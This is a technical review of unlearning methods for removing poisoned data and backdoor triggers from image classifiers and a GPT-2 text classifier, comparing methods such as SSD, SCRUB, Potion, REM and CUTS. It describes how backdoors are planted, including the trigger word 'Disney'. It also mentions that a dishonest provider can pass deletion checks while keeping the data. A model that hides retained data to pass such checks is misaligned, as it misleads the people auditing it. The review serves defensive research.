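The grouping can reveal failures that don't show up in an overall average. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with ten participants, a method called FedOSD produced a model with 81.21 per cent accuracy on the deleted data, almost the same as the retrained models' 81.37 per cent. But on the 5 per cent of samples with the highest memorisation scores, its accuracy was 54.00 per cent, against 23.20 per cent for the retrained models. The FedOSD model had evidently kept much of what the original model had memorised. The measure requires several retrained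 models, so it is practical for research but not for a developer trying to avoid retraining.

Wei and colleagues focus on privacy, where the content of the data matters and the trigger is only a stand-in for it. For a developer repairing a backdoored model, trigger success measures the harm directly, but the planted trigger may be easier to remove than the attacker's.

A low trigger success rate after a deletion request is also ambiguous, because the service may have deleted the data or may have applied a backdoor defence that removed only the trigger's effect. Sommer and colleagues note that users would notice an effective defence if their triggers failed before the request, but users can't detect it this way if the service applies it after the request. More generally, *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* shows that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks, including backdoor-based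 ones, while the model retains information from the data it was supposed to forget.

Planted backdoors are more dependable when a developer uses them to test its own deletion process, because the developer has no reason to cheat. But they leave working triggers in the model until the deletion succeeds. For this case, Sommer and colleagues suggest adding an extra label that the service never uses for real predictions and making it the target of every planted trigger. The developer can then count how often the model outputs this label before and after deletion. If a trigger survives, the service can recognise and discard the answers it produces.

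## Unlearning methods when every poisoned sample is known

An unlearning method is most likely to succeed when the forget set contains all the poisoned samples and nothing else. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods this way, and none removed every kind of poison. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) also used complete forget sets, and most of the methods they tested removed a patch backdoor. The two studies used different poisons and measures, and mostly different methods.

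### How the methods work

The simplest method continues ordinary training on the remaining data. Each step moves the weights $\theta$ a short way against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on a small batch of samples:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The method never uses the forget set. It relies on the idea that removing a few samples hardly changes the total training error, so the best weights without them should be close to the current ones. Noisy gradient descent adds a small random number to each weight's update, which is meant to blur whatever the weights retain about individual samples.

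Two other methods change only the last few layers (three in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests). EUk gives these layers new random weights and retrains them on the remaining data. CFk keeps their weights and trains them further. Neither method changes the earlier layers, so a filter there that detects the trigger would remain.

Gradient ascent uses only the forget set and reverses the direction of training to raise the model's loss on those samples. The original version stored every update made during training and later subtracted the ones that involved forgotten samples. Li and colleagues needed 428 gigabytes to store these updates for one small image network, so most people now take new steps that raise the loss instead.

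Raising the loss on a poisoned sample pushes the model away from the attacker's label but not towards the right one. Let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$, and $z_k$ the score from which it computes that probability. If $t$ is the attacker's class, the loss is $-\log p_t$ and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq t)$$

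An ascent step therefore lowers the score for the attacker's class and raises the score for every other class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives a triggered image of a cat a probability of 0.97 for the attacker's class, 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat". The step raises the score for "dog" twice as much as it raises the score for "cat". *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) uses this gradient to explain trigger shifting, in which the trigger keeps working but leads to a different wrong class.

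Trigger shifting is hard to notice when there are only two classes. If the trigger used to make the model label every film review positive and now makes it label every one negative, the trigger success rate on negative reviews is zero and their corrected accuracy is 100 per cent. Only a test on positive reviews with the trigger would reveal the problem, and the usual formulas exclude these reviews because they belong to the attacker's target class.

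Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training the steps shrink as the model approaches the right answer, but here the push against the attacker's class grows as $p_t$ falls, and the loss has no maximum. NegGrad+ tries to limit the damage by combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the remaining data:

$$w\,L_{\text{remaining}}-(1-w)\,L_{\text{forget}}$$

Pawelczyk and colleagues set $w$ to 0.999, so the forget set had very little weight.

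SCRUB treats the poisoned model as a teacher and trains a second model, the student, to copy it selectively. The student minimises

$$\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\Vert\,\text{student})+L\big]_{\text{remaining}}-\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\Vert\,\text{student})\big]_{\text{forget}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student learns to agree with the teacher and the true labels on the remaining data, and to disagree with the teacher on the forget set. As with gradient ascent, nothing in the second term favours the correct answer.

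Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It estimates how important each weight is to a set of samples from the square of the loss gradient for that weight, averaged over the samples. Let $F_i$ be the importance of weight $i$ to the forget set and $A_i$ its importance to the training data as a whole. If $F_i$ is more than $c$ times $A_i$, SSD shrinks the weight:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda A_i}{F_i},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

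The developer chooses $c$ and $\lambda$. With $c=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight that matters 50 times as much to the forget set is reduced to a fiftieth of its value. This works well only if the poison acts mainly through weights that matter little for ordinary images.

### Eight methods with a tenth of the computation

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive. They did not run every method on every poison. For instance, they ran SSD only in the image tests, excluding the one with indiscriminate poison.

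The table gives results for image networks trained on 750 photographs with recorded random noise. The last column shows the share of those photographs that the noise test identifies when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked photographs.

| Method | Samples it uses | Test accuracy | Noisy photographs identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 2.8% |
| Continued training | Remaining | 90.2% | 2.8% |
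| CFk (last layers trained further) | Remaining | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk (last layers retrained) | Remaining | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Remaining | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| NegGrad+ | Both | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Retrained network | Remaining | 89.9% | 1.0% (expected) |

Noisy gradient descent came closest to complete removal, but left the model 2.6 points less accurate than retraining did. Running it for longer helped, with the share identified falling from 2.0 per cent after 6 epochs to 1.7 after 8 and 1.5 after 10. The changes for the first three methods are small enough to be sampling error.

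The large loss of accuracy with gradient ascent is no surprise, because a network that has forgotten a random selection of correctly labelled photographs should still recognise them about as well as new ones. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put a bound on the difference. For a random forget set of $n$ samples, the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its general accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

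$$2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$$

With 750 samples, a 5-point difference has a probability below 5 per cent. Forcing errors on such samples therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. In tests with unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent steps, either changed the network very little or broke it. A few runs looked successful, but finding them required access to the retrained models' outputs when choosing the learning rate and stopping time.

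Against targeted poison, continued training, CFk and EUk kept the image networks accurate but made little or no difference to the attack. Gradient ascent weakened the attack, but accuracy again fell by well over 10 points. The poisoned images in this attack also have correct labels, and they all come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. Gradient ascent raises the error on these images, which teaches the network to misclassify that class. This may be why the attack and the accuracy declined together.

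The results for indiscriminate poison look quite different. The table shows test accuracy after ten epochs.

| Model | 750 poisoned photographs | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued training | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| NegGrad+ and gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
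| Retrained network | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Continued training is the best method against this poison, though it had no effect on the noise. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" here, but their figures show it recovering between 50 and 74 per cent of the lost accuracy. After two epochs it matched continued training, at about 84 per cent accuracy with 750 poisoned photographs. It then almost stopped improving, perhaps because the student model was still copying a damaged teacher model.

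Two other entries are hard to interpret. EUk's accuracy rose from 29 to 50 per cent between the second and tenth epochs and was still climbing, although the same method reached 88.8 per cent in the noise test. Pawelczyk and colleagues searched only learning rates up to 0.00005 for these results, which may be too low to train new layers in ten epochs. It is also unclear whether noisy gradient descent ended at 10 per cent. A column heading groups it with the two methods that did, but the caption names only those two. That result would be surprising, since the method differs from continued training only by a little noise.

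Even before unlearning, the noise left only a faint trace in GPT-2. With 2.5 per cent of the reviews marked, the test identified 14.3 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Noisy gradient descent reduced this to 11.0 per cent and SCRUB to 13.0 per cent, but accuracy fell to about 81 or 82 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent after retraining. With noisy gradient descent, nearly all of the accuracy loss came in the last fifth of the single epoch allowed, when accuracy fell from 88.2 to 81.4 per cent and the share of marked reviews identified fell from 12.5 to 11.0 per cent. That final drop in the share identified may simply reflect damage to the model.

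None of the six methods tried removed the backdoor from GPT-2. The trigger was the word "Disney", and all 355 training reviews that contained it were given false labels. After EUk, the model classified no reviews correctly and still had a poison success rate of 100 per cent. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining the last layers destroyed the model's ability to produce text, so the 100 per cent rate is weak evidence about whether the trigger still worked. Only 58 test reviews contain "Disney", so a measured success rate near 50 per cent could be off by 13 points either way.

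No method did well on every type of poison. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply the term "unlearning" too loosely to language models, but it still relies on these results for the case of poisoning.

### Why most methods removed a patch backdoor

Li and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch in the bottom right corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of the training data, and labelled them all as class 0. They gave a range of unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned photographs and used the settings from each method's original paper. Most methods reduced trigger success to a low level and kept clean accuracy high. The retrained network still had a trigger success of about 10 per cent because the test included images that really belong to class 0.

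Five methods failed: L-CODEC and four entries in Google's 2023 unlearning competition. L-CODEC made the network assign every image to class 0, so clean accuracy was 10 per cent and the trigger success rate was nearly 100 per cent. One competition entry preserved clean accuracy but left the trigger success rate at 35 per cent.

Only SCRUB and SSD appear in both studies in the same form, so the different choice of methods could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. SSD removed the patch backdoor in Li and colleagues' test, yet Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and it still failed on random noise.

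The type of poison is a better explanation, and *MUBox* contains direct evidence for it. Li and colleagues also ran a label-flipping attack on the same network design and data, swapping the labels of some images between pairs of classes. SSD and several other methods had worked against the patch, but each fell short with 2,500 flipped labels. SSD stopped the network from repeating the false labels but lowered its accuracy. The others restored accuracy, but the network still gave the flipped images their false labels.

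Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute such differences to statistical regularity, their term for how much the corrupted samples have in common. Images with the same patch and the same false label are highly regular, and a few neurons may be enough to encode the link between patch and label. Randomly mislabelled images have no such pattern in common, so the network has to memorise them one by one, which spreads their effects over many weights. Schoepf and colleagues found that Potion, a method built on SSD, removed patch triggers well but seriously damaged the network when the corruption was irregular, even with a complete list of the corrupted samples.

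Li and colleagues' tests on unpoisoned data fit this account. When they used SSD to forget an entire class, which is a very regular forget set, test accuracy was 83.8 per cent, almost the same as the retrained network's 84.2. (Both figures count every image of the forgotten class as an error.) When they used it to forget 1,000 random photographs, accuracy fell from 93.2 to 50.1 per cent. SCRUB also matched retraining when forgetting the whole class, but after the random deletion the network still classified every forgotten photograph correctly, whereas a retrained network got 90 per cent of them right.

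Pawelczyk and colleagues give another reason why SSD failed in their tests: their attacks are "more adversarial in nature". That may be true of the targeted attack, which they optimised to mislead the network. But random noise isn't optimised for anything, so irregularity better explains why SSD failed against it.

False labels probably help as well. Patch backdoor samples in the forget set have wrong labels, so raising the loss on those labels at least initially moves the model in the right direction, whereas it does harm with noise or targeted poison, where the labels are right.

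The measures also differ in strictness. Li and colleagues counted a method as successful if it left trigger success low and clean accuracy high. They did not report how often the repaired networks gave patched images their true labels, so some of the successes could involve trigger shifting. By contrast, a test for recorded noise can fail a model even if it behaves perfectly.

These differences don't explain why the backdoor in GPT-2 survived every method tried on it, because it has a shared trigger and false labels, much like the patch. SCRUB and SSD were not tried. The backdoor might have survived because of the one-epoch limit, something about language models, or the trigger being an ordinary word that GPT-2 had already learned. Finding out would require running the same methods, with equal computation, on a patch backdoor, a word backdoor and a targeted attack.

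### Does poison move the model too far?

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that unlearning fails on poisoned data partly because poisoned samples move the weights further than clean samples do, so a method with a small compute budget can't move the weights back far enough.

They tested this with logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on image features from a clean ResNet-18. Its loss has only one minimum, so the distance between two trained models doesn't depend on randomness in training. They trained the classifier with and without 384 poisoned samples and added up the absolute differences between the weights, then did the same with 384 random clean samples. Removing the poisoned samples changed the weights much more than removing the clean ones, for both indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

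An unlearned deep network's distance from a retrained one is a poor guide to its behaviour. Li and colleagues measured this distance after deleting a fifth of one class. Two unlearning methods produced networks at the same normalised distance, 0.0208, but with test accuracies of 91.5 and 82.4 per cent.

The results for the eight methods don't follow the pattern this explanation predicts either. Indiscriminate poison moved the logistic classifier's weights a long way, but in the deep networks continued training worked better against it than against the other poisons. Continued training had no effect on random noise, and Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't measure how far noise moves the weights. More steps helped noisy gradient descent, as the explanation suggests, but didn't help EUk in the noise test.

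### Does clean data push in the wrong direction?

The other proposed reason is that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data cannot correct. The bright patch that *BadNets* adds to the corner of an image shows how this could happen. Suppose a classifier has one weight for each pixel. The gradient for a weight is the model's error multiplied by the pixel's brightness. A pixel in that corner is always dark in clean images, so training on them gives its weight a gradient of zero, however large the poison has made that weight.

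Many training routines also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but this is slow. Ten epochs of continued training with Pawelczyk and colleagues' settings would shrink the corner weight by only about 2 per cent, assuming batches of 128 photographs.

They tested the idea with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. They generated 10,000 clean samples, computed 1,000 poisoned ones and measured the angle between the updates from clean data and the direction back to the unpoisoned model. The two were almost at right angles. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean samples, enough to move the model by the same distance, and the updates pointed much closer to the required direction.

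The mathematics of linear regression shows where this result comes from. With squared error, the gradient from the clean data at the poisoned weights is

$$g=C\,(\theta_{\text{poisoned}}-\theta_{\text{clean}})$$

where $C$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the clean inputs $x$. In directions where the clean inputs hardly vary, $C$ is close to zero and so is the correction. In the generated data, 950 of the 1,000 input values had a variance of 0.0001, while the other 50 had a variance of 1. Gradient descent corrects an error in the first group 10,000 times more slowly. If the poison has moved the weights by 1 in one of those directions and by 0.01 in one of the others, the cosine of the angle between the update and the required change is only about 0.02.

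The clean comparison samples, by contrast, followed a rule that depended almost entirely on the 50 informative values, so removing those samples moved the model in directions that clean data corrects quickly. The difference between the poisoned and clean cases was therefore largely built into the data. The experiment shows one way unlearning can fail, but it doesn't show how much of the poison's effect in ResNet-18 or GPT-2 lies in directions that clean data doesn't correct quickly.

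If this were the main cause of failure, methods that use the poisoned samples should do better than those that use only clean data. This was roughly true for targeted poison in image networks, where gradient ascent weakened the attack and continued training did not. For random-noise poison, the most effective method was noisy gradient descent, which doesn't use the poisoned samples, though its random updates do move the weights in directions that training on clean data does not. The prediction was wrong for indiscriminate poison, the type used in the linear regression experiment, because continued training on clean data did best. Many sets of weights give a deep network good accuracy, so the network may have recovered without reaching the weights that retraining would produce.

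Unlearning can leave traces of clean data too, although both explanations treat poison as a special case. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which used no poisoned training data, reports that unlearned and retrained models can behave alike on the forgotten samples but differently on slightly altered copies of them.

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

If training on clean data can't correct the weights that respond to a trigger, a developer who knows the trigger can train on clean data with the trigger added. Chapagain and colleagues do this for text classifiers with Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), which inserts the trigger into a copy of each clean text and trains the model to treat the two versions alike. Two terms in the loss penalise differences between the versions, one in the model's output probabilities and the other in its internal representations. Two more terms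 keep the model accurate on clean text and its weights close to their original values.

Unlike gradient ascent, this gives the model a definite target, the answer it would have given without the trigger. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities is at most $\epsilon$, the trigger can't change the probability of any class by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, which is 10 percentage points for $\epsilon=0.02$. Chapagain and colleagues caution that this guarantees nothing about triggers not used in training and doesn't prove deletion.

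The TICU paper reports higher accuracy on triggered text and less trigger shifting than with earlier methods, based on tests on five language models, from DistilBERT with 66 million parameters to three models with about 7 billion. The comparison covers only backdoors. TICU needs the trigger, or a good reconstruction of it, so it can't be applied to targeted or indiscriminate poison, which has no trigger.

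## Removing poison when only part of it has been found

After a real attack, the developer usually knows only some of the poisoned samples. Goel and colleagues call repairing a model from such an incomplete list "corrective unlearning". Many methods that work with a full list fail with a partial one because they train on the remaining data, which still contains the undetected poison. The developer can use a method that needs only a few examples of the poison, or try to find the remaining poisoned samples.

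### The two objectives

A repaired model should give correct answers on the inputs the poison affected and stay accurate on all others. Let $C(U,\alpha)$ be the corrected accuracy after method $U$ has used a fraction α of the poisoned samples, and let $C^*$ be the corrected accuracy of a model trained without any poison. Goel and colleagues' measure of a method, the smallest α that reaches 90 per cent of this reference, is then

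$$\alpha_{90}(U)=\min\{\alpha : C(U,\alpha)\ge 0.9\,C^*\}$$

If the reference model classifies 90 per cent of triggered images correctly, the method has to reach 81 per cent. A low $\alpha_{90}$ means the developer needs to find little of the poison. The measure does not capture lost accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a report should also give the change in clean accuracy.

### Results with partial lists

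For the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Goel and colleagues took 500 images, 1 per cent of the training data, whitened about three pixels in the bottom right corner of each and labelled them all as class zero. For interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They raised α from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, drew the identified samples at random and ran each test three times.

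Retraining without the identified images did not improve results against the backdoor when α was below 0.8, but results against interclass confusion improved steadily as α rose.

Schoepf and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the poisoned samples have in common. A few images with the same patch and false label are enough to teach a network to give that label to every image with the patch. A randomly mislabelled image left in the data mostly harms the network's answer for that image alone.

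If the number of poisoned images left determines whether a backdoor forms, the required α depends on how many images the attacker poisoned. Suppose a backdoor forms whenever at least 50 poisoned images remain. The developer must then find more than 90 per cent of the poisoned images if there are 500, and more than 95 per cent if there are 1,000. An attacker could therefore make up for better inspection by planting more poisoned images.

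Continued training and SCRUB, which both use the remaining data, also did poorly at removing the backdoor when only part of the poison was listed. So did Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original network on everything else. The random network's answers are a poor target when the aim is to restore the correct ones.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights that are unusually important to the forget set, was the exception. It restored corrected accuracy against the backdoor with only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, but greatly reduced accuracy on other images. It brought no improvement against interclass confusion. The table shows the average change in accuracy on unaffected images, in percentage points, and the average run time.

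| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without identified samples | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
| Continued training | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

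Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes that the classifier sorts by whether they contain tumour tissue. The pattern was the same except that SCRUB also did well with small α. With only two classes, pushing the model away from the false label pushes it towards the true one. SCRUB probably didn't just reverse the trigger's effect. Corrected accuracy here includes triggered images from the attacker's target class, so a model that always gave the opposite of the attacker's answer would score about 50 per cent if the classes were equally large.

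In the interclass confusion tests with the fewest swapped labels, the networks classified new images of the two classes almost normally but still gave false labels to the mislabelled training images. A test on new images alone would have missed these errors.

### Why SSD removes a patch but not a confusion

SSD requires the poison to act mainly through a few weights. To test whether it does, Goel and colleagues calculated how much more each weight mattered to the forget set than to the remaining data. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 for the patch backdoor, but the highest ratio for interclass confusion was below 200.

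This fits the difference between a backdoor and confusion between two classes. A network can detect a white patch with a few dedicated weights, and shrinking them does little harm to its other abilities. Telling cats from dogs takes many weights that also help with other animals, so the confusion isn't confined to a small group of weights. Goel and colleagues' evidence is a comparison of two distributions, though, and they didn't test whether the outlying weights alone caused the backdoor.

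SSD works with a small random sample of the poisoned images because it averages each weight's importance over the forget set, and 50 images with the same patch give roughly the same average as 500. The remaining poisoned images have little effect on the averages for the full training data because they make up only about 1 per cent of it.

### Choosing settings without true labels

SSD is sensitive to its settings, and Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each result. Choosing the combination with the best ordinary accuracy could leave the backdoor in place, and using corrected accuracy instead requires the true labels, which the developer may not have. They therefore scored each combination by giving equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and the share of forget-set images for which the model's answer changed.

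This rule can select a repair that does more damage to the model. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) point out in *Potion* that some poisoned images already belonged to the attacker's target class, so their labels are correct and a good repair should leave the model's answers to them unchanged. In a ten-class task, this might apply to a tenth of the poisoned images. Suppose one setting changes 90 per cent of the answers on poisoned images and keeps accuracy at 90 per cent, while another changes all of them and cuts accuracy to 82 per cent. The first scores 90 and the second 91, so the rule selects the second, more damaging repair. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of SSD's large losses.

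Measuring a repair's damage on training data that still contains poison can overstate the damage. A successful repair stops the model from reproducing the false labels, which looks like a loss of accuracy. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, this error can't exceed about one percentage point.

Potion's own search starts with a mild edit and gradually lowers the threshold for shrinking weights. It stops when the model's agreement with the labels in the forget set falls to about 20 per cent of its original level:

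$$\min_c\left|\rho\,\mathrm{Acc}_f(\text{before})-\mathrm{Acc}_f(c)\right|,\qquad \rho=0.2$$

Here $c$ is SSD's threshold and $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is agreement with the possibly false labels. The remaining 20 per cent allows for images whose labels were correct. The search doesn't require the true labels or the number of poisoned samples.

The method relies on most of the labels being false. In a clean-label attack, a properly repaired model would still agree with nearly all of them, so the search would continue until it had damaged the model.

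### Potion's change to SSD and its results

Potion also changes how SSD measures importance. If SSD wrongly estimates that a weight's importance to all the data is close to zero, the weight's importance to the forget set looks huge by comparison, and SSD shrinks the weight even though the model depends on it.

An earlier variant of SSD measured how strongly each weight affected the squared length of the model's output vector $f$. Potion uses the length itself. The two are related by

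$$\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}=2\lVert f\rVert\,\frac{\partial \lVert f\rVert}{\partial\theta_i}$$

so squaring gives extra weight to inputs with large outputs. In a small simulation, Schoepf and colleagues found fewer extreme importance values without the square.

They repeated the backdoor tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and added a test in which the developer has found just one poisoned image. The table averages their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results. It gives corrected accuracy as a percentage of what a network retrained without any poison achieves, and changes in clean accuracy in percentage points.

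| Method | Corrected accuracy, α from 0.1 to 1 | Change in clean accuracy | Corrected accuracy, one image found | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% | −1.34 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% | 0 |
| SSD with Goel and colleagues' settings | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without identified samples | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% | +0.11 |
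| No repair | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% | 0 |

The unrepaired networks scored 18.24 per cent, partly because the attacker's answer is correct for images of class zero. Measured from that baseline, Potion recovered about 92 per cent of the lost accuracy, SSD 80 per cent and retraining 27 per cent. SSD's average falls short of the 90 per cent criterion, so its success from α = 0.1 doesn't hold equally for every amount of poison.

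Both changes helped. The search alone reduced SSD's damage by about a third, from 5.68 to 3.76 points. The paper reports a reduction of more than half, but that figure matches a comparison in which the importance measure also changed.

Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. A single run of SSD took 4.4 seconds, so trying 50 settings one after another would take longer than retraining.

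### Methods that handle other kinds of corruption

Potion's success is limited to poison with a strong common pattern. Schoepf and colleagues later developed Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) to handle random wrong labels and interclass confusion as well. The REM paper describes four steps:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Raise the original network's error on the forget set, using a method that avoids the runaway damage of gradient ascent.
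3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the forget set, while continuing to raise the original part's error on the forget set.
4. Delete the new neurons.

In the third step, every image passes through the whole original network and a random subset of the new neurons. All images in the forget set use the same subset, so those neurons can easily learn the corruption. If this works, undiscovered poison will also act through the new neurons and be removed with them.

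Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, using a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity. The table gives averages over all 30 combinations of three kinds of corruption and ten values of α.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images, by true labels | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% |
| Retraining without identified samples | 53.61% | 90.46% |
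| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% |
| SCRUB | 47.09% | 90.71% |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% |

REM did best overall with the same settings throughout. The average is less useful for choosing between the other methods, because gradient ascent and Potion both work on some kinds of corruption and fail on others. The first column covers only corrupted training images, so it doesn't show how often a trigger would still work on new images.

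RELOAD, the method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, saves the loss gradient for the full training data. It subtracts the gradient for the remaining data to get the forget set's share, which it uses to take one gradient ascent step and choose which weights to reset. It then trains the model on the remaining data. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD reached high corrected accuracy even when only 10% of them had been identified (α = 0.1).

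That result is surprising because the final training includes the 90 images nobody found, and it is unclear why those images don't restore the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher corrected the poisoning better than RELOAD but took much more computation. Goel and colleagues had found Bad Teacher ineffective, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on the test conditions.

### Repair without the training data

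A developer who no longer has the training data can't use any identified samples. If the trigger is known, though, the developer can put it on other images. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use such images to make the backdoor stronger, then move the weights the opposite way. If $\theta$ are the poisoned model's weights and $\theta_{\text{proxy}}$ the weights after further training on the newly poisoned images, the repaired weights are

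$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta-s\,(\theta_{\text{proxy}}-\theta)$$

The method, called CUTS, increases $s$ until the trigger succeeds on no more than 1 per cent of these images. It assumes that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task move the weights in largely separate directions.

Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS on CLIP, a pre-trained image model, using 2 per cent of the original training images, which they had set aside. They scored each model by multiplying its clean accuracy by the share of triggered images that did not get the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3 per cent, against 94.5 per cent for a model trained without poison and 54.5 per cent for Potion. When a tenth or a fifth of the CIFAR-10 data was poisoned, Potion removed the trigger's effect but cut clean accuracy to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

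These attacks were much larger than the ones in Potion's own CIFAR tests, which poisoned at most 2 per cent of the data. The combined score also rises when a triggered image gets another wrong label, so it doesn't measure corrected accuracy. CUTS may also depend on pre-training. In tests with wrong labels instead of triggers, it recovered on average 69.4 per cent of the lost accuracy in CLIP models but only 34.7 per cent in networks trained from random weights.

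### Influence functions

A developer who has found only a few of the poisoned samples can try to find more. Goel and colleagues note that this may be impossible when few samples are known, the data has many dimensions and the poison is hard to recognise. The developer can also start from a wrong answer the model gave and look for the training samples that contributed to it.

Retraining once without each sample would answer this directly but is far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing sample $z_i$ from $n$ training samples changes the weights by approximately $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$. The resulting change in the loss on a test input $z$ is therefore approximately $I(z_i,z)/n$, where

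$$I(z_i,z)=\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta)$$

A positive score means removing the sample would raise the loss, so the sample supports the label given to $z$. Some papers negate the score, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts $\theta x$, where $x$ is 1 if a certain pixel is bright and 0 if dark, and the loss is $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The training data has four poisoned images with a bright pixel and label 1, one clean image with a bright pixel and label 0, and five clean images with a dark pixel and label 0. Training gives $\theta=0.8$, and $H$ is the average of $x^2$, or 0.5.

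A test image with the bright pixel has a gradient of $0.8-1=-0.2$ if its label is 1, the attacker's answer, and 0.8 if its label is 0. The table gives the score of each kind of training image for each of these labels.

| Training image | Gradient | Score with label 1 | Score with label 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, bright pixel | −0.2 | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Clean, bright pixel | 0.8 | −0.32 | 1.28 | +1.60 |
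| Clean, dark pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the poisoned images support the attacker's answer, and only their scores fall when the label changes. The formula predicts that removing one poisoned image would raise the loss on the attacker's answer by $0.08/10=0.008$. Retraining without that image gives $\theta=0.75$ and raises the loss by 0.011, so the estimate is too low but reasonable.

Adding the scores for all four poisoned images predicts a rise of 0.032. Retraining without them gives $\theta=0$ and a rise of 0.48, 15 times larger. The formula describes small changes around the current model, but removing a whole attack can change the model completely. The scores may still rank the samples usefully even when they badly underestimate the group's effect.

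### Tracing poison from one wrong answer

In *Δ-Influence*, Li and colleagues use the fall in scores to find poison. After giving the affected test input a random new label and altering the image, the method calculates how much each training sample's influence has changed:

$$\Delta_{ij}=I\big(z_i,g_j(z)\big)-I(z_i,z)$$

where $g_j$ is the $j$th combination of new label and altered image. The method repeats this with several combinations and flags a training sample if its score falls below a chosen limit in nearly all of them. A clean sample may show a large fall once, but is less likely to do so every time.

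Changing the label matters most for finding the poison, and changing the image as well mainly reduces false alarms. In one CIFAR-10 test, changing only the label found all the poisoned samples, but just 6.3 per cent of the flagged samples were poisoned. Changing both the label and the image still found them all and raised that share to 13.3 per cent. Changing only the image found 26.4 per cent of the poisoned samples.

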